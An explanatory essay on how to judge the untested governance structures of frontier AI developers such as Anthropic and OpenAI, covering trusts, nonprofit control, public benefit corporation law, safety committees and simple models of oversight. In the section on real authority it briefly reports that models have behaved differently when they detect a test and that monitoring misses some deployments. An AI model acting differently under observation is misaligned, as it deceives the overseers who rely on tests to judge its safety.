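# Judging untested corporate governance at AI companies

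## What a governance structure at an AI company is and when it counts as untested

A company's governance structure is the set of legal rules that determine who chooses its leaders and who can remove them, inform them and overrule them. Most large American companies use similar rules, but a few developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) use different ones. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board of directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the for-profit business. Both companies present these rules as a way to give a public mission weight when it conflicts with profit.

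Such occasions are rare, and until one comes the rules exist mainly on paper. Investors, regulators, employees, and founders thinking of copying the rules still have to decide how far to rely on them. It is hard to say whether anyone can judge such a structure before a crisis, partly because "untested" covers several situations that take some company law to tell apart.

### How control works in an ordinary company

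Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a corporation's affairs under the direction of a board. Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director early, in most cases without giving a reason. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Directors of a large company run very little themselves, so their main power is choosing and dismissing the chief executive, and whoever elects a majority of the board holds that power indirectly.

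Companies can change much of this in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document they file with the state. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue classes of shares with full votes, limited votes or none. The certificate may also give one class the right to elect its own directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The unusual structures at AI companies rely largely on these permissions.

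Directors and managers also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Care roughly means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means not using the company for their own ends. For example, if a director stands to gain from a deal with the company, Delaware law shields the deal from challenge if informed directors with no stake in it approve it, disinterested shareholders approve it, or its terms are fair. Shareholders can sue over a breach of fiduciary duty, but the general public cannot.

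Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's bid for Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The bid so far exceeded the company's worth, as estimated by the directors' advisers, that according to Gadinis, rejecting it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square.

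### Why some founders wanted more

Anthropic argued against relying on these defaults when it announced its trust in 2023. Only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so directors' incentives all favour shareholder returns. This does limited damage when the people a company affects can bargain with it, as customers, workers and suppliers can. Economists call harm to people outside the bargain, such as factory pollution, an externality. Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large externalities, including threats to all of humanity, before law and custom had adapted.

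Competition adds to the problem because a developer that holds a model back for more testing may fall behind one that does not, and its investors bear the loss. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in the ABC News article whether American developers would rethink their guardrails as they face Chinese models with fewer restrictions. Shareholder votes and lawsuits also correct a board only after it has erred, which is little use if the error was to release a model that helps somebody cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave extreme events of this sort, not its daily business, as the reason for changing its governance.

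One weakness of this argument is that reducing shareholders' control over a board does not by itself give the public more control. Kreps describes a Silicon Valley bubble whose members sincerely think their work is good for humanity, and a board that answers only to people who think this way may be no more careful than one that answers to investors. Anthropic also holds that commercial success and safety mostly support each other, because safety research needs expensive frontier models. If that is right, an unusual structure is useful only in a conflict case, a decision in which the company's mission and its commercial interest call for different choices.

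### The building blocks

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is the mildest departure from the ordinary company. It is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's certificate commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. If Twitter had been a PBC when Elon Musk offered to buy it, its directors could have weighed his fitness as an owner against the price he offered.

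The public benefit corporation form gives a board wide discretion and imposes few requirements. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions fail that standard. A board would very probably meet it whether it delayed a lucrative model for a year or released it next week. Owning shares in the company does not on its own give a director a conflict of interest. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of how well it has promoted the benefit, but the board sets the objectives and picks the measures. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its own rules require it.

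Directors owe no duty to the people or causes that the benefit concerns, so anyone harmed by a careless release would have no claim under these provisions. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

For very large companies those thresholds are far apart. Figures in OpenAI's *Our structure* imply that the business was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so 2% was $10 billion. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion shortly before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Two percent of that is $30 billion, but shareholders in a listed company need only meet the $2 million threshold, which is roughly one 750,000th of the company's value. A modest fund can now bring a case against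 Anthropic's directors, though it would still have to show that they decided without informing themselves, had a personal interest, or did something no sensible person would approve, and a fund usually cares about the share price.

Nonprofit control goes further, because it changes who picks the directors. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general supervise them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed as a condition of its restructuring, confirms that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit business, and can also remove them. If the Foundation's directors used that power against the mission, an attorney general could take them to court, a protection for the public that PBC law alone does not provide.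 The strength of the nonprofit's control depends largely on how separate the two boards are, however, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business.

A company can instead create a special class of shares and place it in a trust. Trustees must use the property they hold for somebody else, often named beneficiaries such as a founder's children, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so its founders must decide who else can enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust") is a purpose trust. It holds the company's Class T stock, which elects most of the directors but carries no claim on profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, write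 in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the Trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

Founder supervoting shares are far more familiar. They give founders a larger part of the votes than of the company's value. At Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of all votes. SpaceX now owns xAI, Musk's AI developer, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of SpaceX votes at 85.1%. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic also went public with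 more than one class, and a single Class F share gives its seven co-founders jointly 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Supervoting shares protect founders from other shareholders, but they protect a company's mission only as long as the founders care about it.

A board safety committee is a group of directors with authority over risky decisions. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, but the board can ordinarily take them back. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some protection against that. It belongs to the nonprofit, its chair is not a director of the business, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's company board has a safety and risk committee, whose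 members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Such committees get involved late. Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can step in only if it learns of a problem in time. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say on a release.

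### Who elects the directors

As of December 2026 the main American frontier developers combine these devices as follows.

| Developer | Who elects the board | Devices in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote | PBC, purpose trust with special shares, founder supervoting share, safety committee |
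| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | PBC, nonprofit control, safety committee in the nonprofit |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, through supervoting shares | Founder supervoting shares |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | All voting shareholders; Page and Brin hold just over half of the votes | Founder supervoting shares |
| Meta | All shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Founder supervoting shares |
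| Microsoft, Amazon | All shareholders, one vote per share | None |

Outside investors can outvote insiders only at the companies in the last row. Buyers of Anthropic's public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a board election, according to the filing that Lichtenberg quotes. Nasdaq's rules add little protection, because they exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board, from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to seat its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

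Anthropic and xAI are more alike in law than their entries make them look. SpaceX's *S-1/A* describes a special class of shares that elects a majority of the board and a general vote that fills the remaining seats. Anthropic's elections work the same way. Musk controls both votes at SpaceX and has a large financial stake in the result, while trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic control the vote for its board majority.

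OpenAI's entry needs a qualification, because the memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group critical of the company's plans, explains why: shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%. If the Foundation's shares count in such a vote, its opponents would need about nine tenths of all the shares it does not own, and Microsoft could stop them by abstaining. Shareholders are therefore unlikely to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes at those holdings, but the risk would grow if its stake shrank.

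### What "untested" means

A governance structure is untested if nobody has used its key powers in a serious conflict, either at the company itself or at a close analogue. Key powers are the ones the founders built the structure to provide, such as removing directors, blocking a release or refusing a sale. A conflict is serious when people with the means to resist, such as a popular chief executive or a large investor, oppose the use of the power. A close analogue is another company where the same sort of body held the same sort of power against opponents of comparable strength, though whether a particular company is similar enough is a matter of judgment.

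By this definition, age alone does not make a structure tested. When trustees fill an empty board seat with a candidate everybody likes, they exercise a legal right, but nobody learns what would happen if management objected. For Kreps, the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Calling a structure tested does not mean it worked, since a power that somebody used and then lost also counts as tested.

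The label "untested" also applies to each power separately. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned four days later, so the board's power over the chief executive has been through a serious conflict. It is less clear that this was a conflict case, because an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety. The safety committee's power to halt a release is separate, and it becomes tested when the committee stops a release that management wants.

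Structures can be untested for different reasons, and the reason affects what evidence could help. Sometimes no company has worked under a particular rule before, so the only evidence is the rule's drafting and the reasoning behind it. Sometimes each part has been used before but the combination is new, so there is no record of how the parts affect one another. Sometimes a familiar arrangement operates at a new scale, where earlier cases are informative but the money and the possible harm are much larger.

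Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance structure "novel", and it is mainly a new combination of existing parts. Delaware law already provided for PBCs, purpose trusts and shares that elect their own directors, and company founders had long held supervoting shares. The Trust's four directors could outvote the other three, but the co-founders, who include the chief executive and the president, control nearly every other shareholder vote. Experience with purpose trusts or supervoting founders gives little guidance on a dispute between the Trust and the co-founders. The scale is also new. The listed PBCs that ABC News names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller.

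OpenAI's structure also combines established elements at a new scale, but one of its rules is nearly new. The PBC statute requires directors to balance several interests, whereas OpenAI Group's certificate requires them to consider only the mission, and disregard shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The rule relies on an old provision that lets a certificate alter the board's role, but there is no experience of how directors of a huge business would distinguish a safety issue from a commercial one. Not For Private Gain, for instance, criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

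Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX use established forms of governance at a new scale. Structures like theirs have a long record, but it mostly covers investors' returns. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures do not show whether a founder with a majority of the votes would hold back a profitable and dangerous model.

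Microsoft and Amazon have the ordinary corporate structure, which is the best tested because boards and shareholders have used its powers in many fights. But it has no body whose job is to put a public mission ahead of profit, so its history offers little guidance on how such a body would fare.

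## What it means for a structure to work

A claim that a governance structure works can mean at least six different things. In this list, "overseers" means the trustees, nonprofit directors or committee members whose job is to protect the company's mission.

1. Validity: a court would uphold the structure.
2. Power: the legal documents let the overseers change or stop a decision.
3. Information: the overseers hear of important decisions in time and understand them well enough to judge them.
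4. Independence: they do not rely on the people they oversee for money, position or standing.
5. Action: in a conflict case, they would use their power.
6. Improvement: their using it would serve the mission better than leaving the decision to management.

A structure fully works only when all six claims hold. Lawyers can check validity and power largely by reading documents, so evidence for these two is the easiest to get, and people may mistake it for evidence for the other four. Suppose a structure is certainly valid and certainly gives its overseers power, and each of the other four claims has an 80% chance of holding if the claims above it hold. The chance that all six hold is only about 41%.

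Anthropic's rules in early 2026 were valid, as far as anyone knows, but may have given the Trust too little power. The Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors (57%). *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points to a clause in the company's certificate that could make some decisions require either 61% of the directors or the consent of one director elected by certain investors. A private agreement listed those decisions. If the list was long, the Trust's directors could block major decisions but not make them alone. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that the clause was no longer in the certificate by October 2026. However, the trust agreement was not public then, so outsiders could not fully check even the Trust's formal power.

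Overseers can have power but lack information. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. This right is also less useful when trustees don't know what to ask for, since they won't request a worrying test result they have never heard of.

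The best-informed overseers are often the least independent, because people learn most about a company by working in it or with it. Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the business, which helps them follow what it does. But part of the profit goes to the Foundation, and Fried and Reiter note that its directors can direct the money to causes they favour. Directors who block a profitable product therefore reduce a budget they help to spend. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

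Independent overseers may still decline to act if they expect to lose. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors may hesitate to stop a project because its engineers could take it to another company or start their own.

At Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, independent directors acted but did not improve the outcome. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give these directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the seller everything it needed to stay in business permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.) At an AI company, competitors also make improvement harder. If a company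 drops a dangerous but profitable project and a less careful rival picks it up, the overseers may have changed little except who does the harm.

### Why the better-informed party often decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides a standard economic model of the gap between power and information. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as management, face several projects that at first all look the same to both. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. Some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.

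Both sides can spend effort on finding out which project is which. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and higher probabilities cost more effort. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their aims agree. The principal has formal authority and can always overrule the agent. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

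EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose a part-time board understands one proposal in ten (E = 0.1), management understands nine in ten (e = 0.9), and α = 0.6. The board makes the real decision 10% of the time, management makes it 81% of the time, and nothing goes ahead in the remaining 9%. The board gets 59% of what it would get if it were always informed. Nobody has broken a rule or defied the board, which could have said no every time.

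Several things lower E, and most of them apply to trustees with other jobs. Their time is scarce, and they may have too many matters to follow. If several people share the benefit of oversight, each has a reason to leave the work to the others, although a larger group can still end up better informed. In the model, the sooner a product will be obsolete, the less the principal investigates before approving it. Frontier models soon lose their lead, so companies lose a lot by delaying them. Aghion and Tirole compare company directors with the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once they receive it.

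The model also predicts when management will volunteer information. Sharing information makes it easier for the board to investigate and overrule management. Management gains from this only if the share of its best outcome that it would get under the board's choice is larger than e, its own chance of being informed. In the example above, management would volunteer information only if it expected the board's favourite project to give it more than 90% of what it wanted. Management therefore shares less as its aims diverge from the board's. In a conflict case they diverge sharply, so trustees who depend on management's goodwill for information may lose it just when they need it. They need sources that management does not control, such as outside testers or staff who can report to them directly.

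Two of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. The first is that the principal expects an unknown proposal to be better than nothing, so she approves what she does not understand. A safety committee that fears a catastrophe may not expect that. Aghion and Tirole observe in a footnote that if one of the plausible projects would harm the principal, she can refuse everything until the agent proves that the proposal is not the harmful one. A committee can do the same if no model can be released without its consent. But this depends on the second assumption, that the agent can offer proof the principal can verify, and management may have none. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, an essay on Anthropic's flotation, cites the company's warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

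The model also assumes that the principal's decision to overrule the agent is final. In a real company, the chief executive may have the support of staff, investors or the press. Practical power is what a body can do and enforce, given its information, its allies and what it would lose by acting. It is therefore broader than real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and even a fully informed board can lack practical power.

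### Powers meant for rare cases

Many oversight bodies are backstops. Management acts without asking them, and they step in only when something is badly wrong. Aghion and Tirole call a version of this "contingent delegation" and give impeachment as an example. Overruling the agent is burdensome, so the principal does it only when a large loss is at stake. A good backstop is therefore inactive most of the time.

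Routine work shows whether a committee's members read the papers, get answers and understand the technology, but it is weak evidence of whether they would defy a chief executive. If only two of 100 releases bring a committee into conflict with the chief executive, a committee that would give way both times can have the same record on the other 98 as one that would stand firm. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about two decades before the arrangement broke down.

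A power can also have an effect without anyone using it. In 2022, after Elon Musk bought a large stake in Twitter, the board adopted a poison pill, a defence that let the directors block an outside buyer. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) explains that the pill gave Musk a reason to negotiate with the directors instead of going around them to the shareholders, and he did negotiate. Judging the pill by how often it blocked a purchase would miss this effect.

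A safety committee could work the same way, with management dropping dangerous plans because it expects a refusal. But a committee that has never vetoed anything may be either respected or irrelevant. Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of how often superiors overrule their subordinates must correct for "self-censorship", since people do not propose what they know will be rejected. Outsiders would need to know which plans management changed or abandoned before the committee reviewed them, and why, to tell whether the committee is respected.

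A committee deters management only if management expects it to stand firm, whether or not it actually would. A timid committee can therefore restrain a chief executive who thinks it is brave, but only until the first time it backs down.

Overseers can be deterred as well. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this power a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. Writing before the flotation, Fried and Reiter expect it to discourage the Trust's directors from taking steps that most shareholders strongly oppose. They doubt that shareholders would use it if humanity were truly in danger, partly because shareholders would fear public criticism or government intervention. But they accept that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. If shareholders never use the power, the trustees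 may never have needed restraining, or they may have given up on steps that shareholders would oppose.

### Permission to weigh the public interest and a duty to do so

Overseers may be free to put the mission first without being obliged to. The sale of Twitter to Musk in 2022 helps show the difference. Gadinis told ABC News that the directors were not free to refuse so high a bid, and that a public benefit charter would have given them that freedom.

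Bebchuk and colleagues think Twitter's directors already had the power to protect employees and the company's values. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, directors who have decided to sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. But until they signed an agreement, Twitter's directors could have kept the poison pill in place and refused to sell, on the ground that the offer was too low or threatened the company's culture. They also could have made severance pay for staff a condition of the deal. They did not seek even informal pledges about employees or the company's stated values, while shareholders other than Musk gained more than $10 billion over the earlier share price.

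Others read the law more narrowly. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note, says that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other groups only so far as this helps shareholders financially. National Law Review's *The Horror! The Horror!* (2023) points out that the Twitter study objects only that the directors' duties clashed with the company's promises, and does not accuse the directors of breaking those duties. The two sides disagree about how much freedom the directors had, but neither argues that they had a duty to protect the public interest.

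Allowing directors to weigh the interests of employees, customers and communities seems to change little by itself. An earlier study, which shares two authors with the Twitter study, examined more than 100 acquisitions between 2000 and 2019 of companies under state laws that give directors this permission. Corporate leaders generally disregarded those interests when they negotiated the terms.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have an additional duty under the Delaware Code, which states that they "shall" balance the three interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had described this balancing only as legally permissible. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report the first ruling on the duty, from July 2026. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, summarises the ruling by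 saying that directors "can and must" balance the interests.

The case, *Drakes Landing*, also shows how little the duty may demand. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash. Two lenders that owned about a quarter of its shares offered money on terms that could raise their stake to about 85%, at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, alleging that they had not looked hard enough for a better one. The court held that the Revlon duty to seek the best price does not bind PBC directors. It dismissed the suit because the shareholders had complained only about money and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the students or the public benefit. Cooley observes that the directors won without showing that they had balanced anything. The court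 left open whether it might examine a PBC's sale more strictly in a future case.

If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider Musk's fitness as an owner, but they could still have sold to him, because they would have had to weigh the public interest without having to put it first. OpenAI has a stricter rule, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues. Anthropic has no such rule for its directors and trustees, and Fried and Reiter note that these overseers could always choose to put investors first. Under most of these structures, whether overseers would act when investors' interests conflict with the public interest depends more on who they are than on what the law requires.

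### Three hard cases

If a committee blocks a model that turns out to be safe, whether that counts as a failure of improvement depends on what the committee knew. Suppose the evidence pointed to a 5% chance of a disaster costing 100 times the model's profit. The expected loss was then five times the profit, so blocking was right even though the model would prove harmless 19 times out of 20. Improvement therefore has to mean better results on average, across all the cases that look alike when the overseers decide. A committee that stops many useful products over remote risks would fail this standard. Fried and Reiter agree with other critics that overseers may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much, a risk that has had less attention.

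If the committee approves a model after careful review and the model then does serious harm, the committee has not failed to act, provided the evidence favoured release. Judging its review requires knowing where the evidence came from and whether worse evidence would have led to a refusal. If management supplied all the evidence and the committee had no way to check it, the review may have been a formality. Delaware law would probably protect the directors either way, because courts consider whether they were informed and disinterested, not whether they were right. One such disaster may be bad luck, but if careful reviews keep ending in disasters, the overseers do not understand what they are approving.

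Cases where a chief executive does the right thing unasked are harder to classify. Gadinis cites the founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus, which says the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue". If the founders made that choice freely, it is good evidence about the founders. Crediting the structure requires comparing the decision with what would have happened at the same company under a different structure. The same founders with unlimited power might have decided the same way. The Trust could still deserve some credit if the founders expected its directors to object, or if those directors would have replaced executives who cared less. But outsiders who see a good outcome under good managers learn little about what the structure would do under bad ones.

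### Whose standard applies

Founders, investors and the public want different things from a structure, so they can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it works. Founders want the company to stay on the course they set, and they may count their own control as a success because they trust themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A founder might see that as protection against misguided trustees, while an outsider might see it as letting people help dismiss their own supervisors.

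Investors mostly want to know how much the overseers could cost them. During the fight over Ben & Jerry's, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than the ice cream business was worth. An investor who remembers this will see a kill switch on the overseers' power as good design. The same switch looks like a weakness to the public, which has no shares to sell and bears the harm if a dangerous model gets out. People who care about the mission also differ in what they expect. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety, and it could do the first job well without attempting the second.

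Fried and Reiter offer a test that doesn't require choosing between investors and the mission. If overseers hurt investors but advance the mission, the arrangement may have worked as intended. If they hurt investors and also set back the mission as they understand it, the arrangement has clearly failed. This standard is fair to the overseers, but it leaves their understanding of the mission unexamined, and someone who disagreed with the Ben & Jerry's directors about Israel would not regret their failure.

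### Is a public benefit too vague to measure?

Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics object that nobody can say whether a company has met such a goal. AI company leaders expect the technology to cure diseases and create prosperity, so they can describe almost any release as a benefit. Delaware law does not say how much weight PBC directors should give each interest, and Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third, or a fifth. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, adds that in the fifteen years since the first PBC law, no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission, partly because companies write their missions too broadly for any fact to prove a breach.

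Variant's remedy is to put specific wording for both the mission and the veto in the certificate of incorporation. Cooley gives PBCs similar advice, because directors can only balance interests that they have identified. But specific wording goes out of date, and few people in 2021 could have listed the dangers of the models of 2026. Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that nobody can describe the projects in advance, so the contract settles who decides instead of what to do. If founders could define the public benefit precisely, they could write it as a rule and would need trustees much less. Some vagueness is therefore a reason to have trustees, though it also makes them hard to hold to account.

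The objection also applies unevenly to the six claims. Nobody has to measure the benefit to humanity to find out whether trustees can remove a director or see test results, or whether they depend on the company for income. The objection is more serious for action, because overseers who gave in to management can say that they weighed the interests and decided in favor of profit. It is most serious for improvement. Even there, people who disagree about what would benefit humanity may agree that certain outcomes would harm it, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

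Companies can also narrow the mission themselves. A PBC's regular statement to its shareholders must include objective facts, and its certificate may require an outside standard or certification. Gadinis recommends that a company choose its own principles for contested questions, apply them openly to real decisions, and monitor and report its failures. Outsiders could then check whether the company kept its own rules, which is much easier than measuring its benefit to humanity. Gadinis thinks Anthropic does well on principles and decisions and is weakest on monitoring. But a company can loosen its rules when they hurt its business, as Fried and Reiter say Anthropic did in early 2026 under pressure from competitors. Published rules are therefore useful for judging a company only if someone other than management has a say in changing them.

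## Why a few quiet years prove little

A new governance structure usually builds up several years without a public fight before anyone has to rely on it. Supporters may read those years as a sign that it works, and critics as a sign that its overseers do nothing. A fairly strong argument says that the record supports neither reading:

1. Too few companies use such a structure for anyone to compare results.
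2. Conflict cases are rare, so most years contain no test.
3. Boards decide in private, so outsiders miss some of the tests that do occur.
4. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened at the same company under a different structure.
5. Founders choose the structure that suits them, so a company's good conduct may come from its founders.
6. The rules change during the trial, so part of the record belongs to a structure that no longer exists.

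Each premise is largely true, but each has exceptions.

The shortage of companies mainly makes it hard to measure how often a structure fails. One well-documented case can still show that it can fail. Unilever's response to the Ben & Jerry's board showed that a contractual right to protect a brand's mission may not stop a determined parent company. Many parts of the new structures have also been used elsewhere, including at older companies with a similar mission. It is harder to generalise from one success, because overseers who win once may have faced a weak opponent.

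Conflicts between caution and revenue may be more frequent at AI companies than at most others, because a frontier developer decides several times a year whether to release a model and how long to test it first. Most of these conflicts are small, though, and winning a two-week delay does not show that overseers could win a dispute over the company's main product.

Serious conflicts are hard to keep secret. Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI became public the day it happened, and American securities rules require a listed company to report when a director resigns over a disagreement with it. But most conflicts that become public are ones that somebody lost badly. Outsiders hear nothing when a chief executive quietly accepts a refusal, so the public record probably leaves out more successes than failures.

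Researchers can sometimes find a substitute for the missing counterfactual. In 1990 Massachusetts passed a law imposing staggered boards on companies incorporated there. Shareholders of these companies elect only some of the directors each year, usually a third, so a challenger needs two elections to win a majority. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) compares Massachusetts companies that had not chosen this rule with similar companies in other states. No legislature has imposed a purpose trust on a group of AI companies, and there are too few such companies to form two groups.

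Founders do not always get the structure they want. California's attorney general made some of OpenAI's present rules a condition of its restructuring, so good conduct under those rules would be harder to attribute to the founders' own preferences. When a founder does choose to give up a valuable power, that can be evidence of sincerity, because an insincere founder might have kept it. But it is evidence only about the founder at the time of the choice, and people adopt such structures partly because they or their successors may change.

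A company's past record is less useful once its governance rules change. For instance, Anthropic's certificate no longer contains the clause that may have kept the Trust's directors from making some decisions alone, so the Trust acted under somewhat different rules before that change. Outsiders can still learn from the changes themselves by asking who proposed each one, who could have blocked it, and whether it gave the overseers more or less power. If a company loosens its rules whenever they become expensive, outsiders learn something about who holds power in practice, even without seeing a contested vote.

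### What three quiet years are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows roughly how weak the record is. It multiplies the odds that a structure works by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the structure works divided by its probability if the structure does not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In this example, "works" means only that the overseers would act in a conflict case, which is one of the word's six meanings.

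Suppose an observer initially thinks a company's governance structure is equally likely to work or fail. Suppose also that a visible conflict arises in 10% of years, and that overseers act in 80% of conflicts if the structure works and 20% if it fails. In any one year, the chance of seeing them act is then 8% if the structure works (10% × 80%) and 2% if it fails (10% × 20%). The chance of seeing no act is 92% if it works and 98% if it fails.

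Suppose a working governance structure has an 8% chance of acting in any given year, and a failing one has a 2% chance. The chance of seeing no act in three years is then 0.92³, or about 78%, for a working structure and 0.98³, or about 94%, for a failing one. The likelihood ratio is 0.78/0.94, or about 0.83, so three quiet years lower the probability that the structure works from 50% to about 45%.

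Three years without a visible act therefore count slightly against the structure, because a working one would have been somewhat more likely to produce an act. The evidence is weak because there is a 73% chance that no conflict arose in those years, which would have left the structure nothing to act on. An observer who could confirm that no conflict had arisen would still put the chance that the structure works at exactly 50%.

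A single conflict is much more informative. If the overseers act, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. If they do not act, the ratio is 1/4 and the probability falls to 20%. About 22 years without a visible act would lower the probability as far as one conflict in which the overseers did not act.

These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

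| Assumption | After three years without a visible act | After one conflict, overseers act | After one conflict, overseers do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45% | 80% | 20% |
| Conflicts in 2% of years | 49% | 80% | 20% |
| Conflicts in 30% of years | 35% | 80% | 20% |
| Working structures act in 60% of conflicts, failing ones in 40% | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| Working structures act in 95% of conflicts, failing ones in 5% | 43% | 95% | 5% |
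| Observer starts at 80% | 77% | 94% | 50% |
| Observer starts at 20% | 17% | 50% | 6% |

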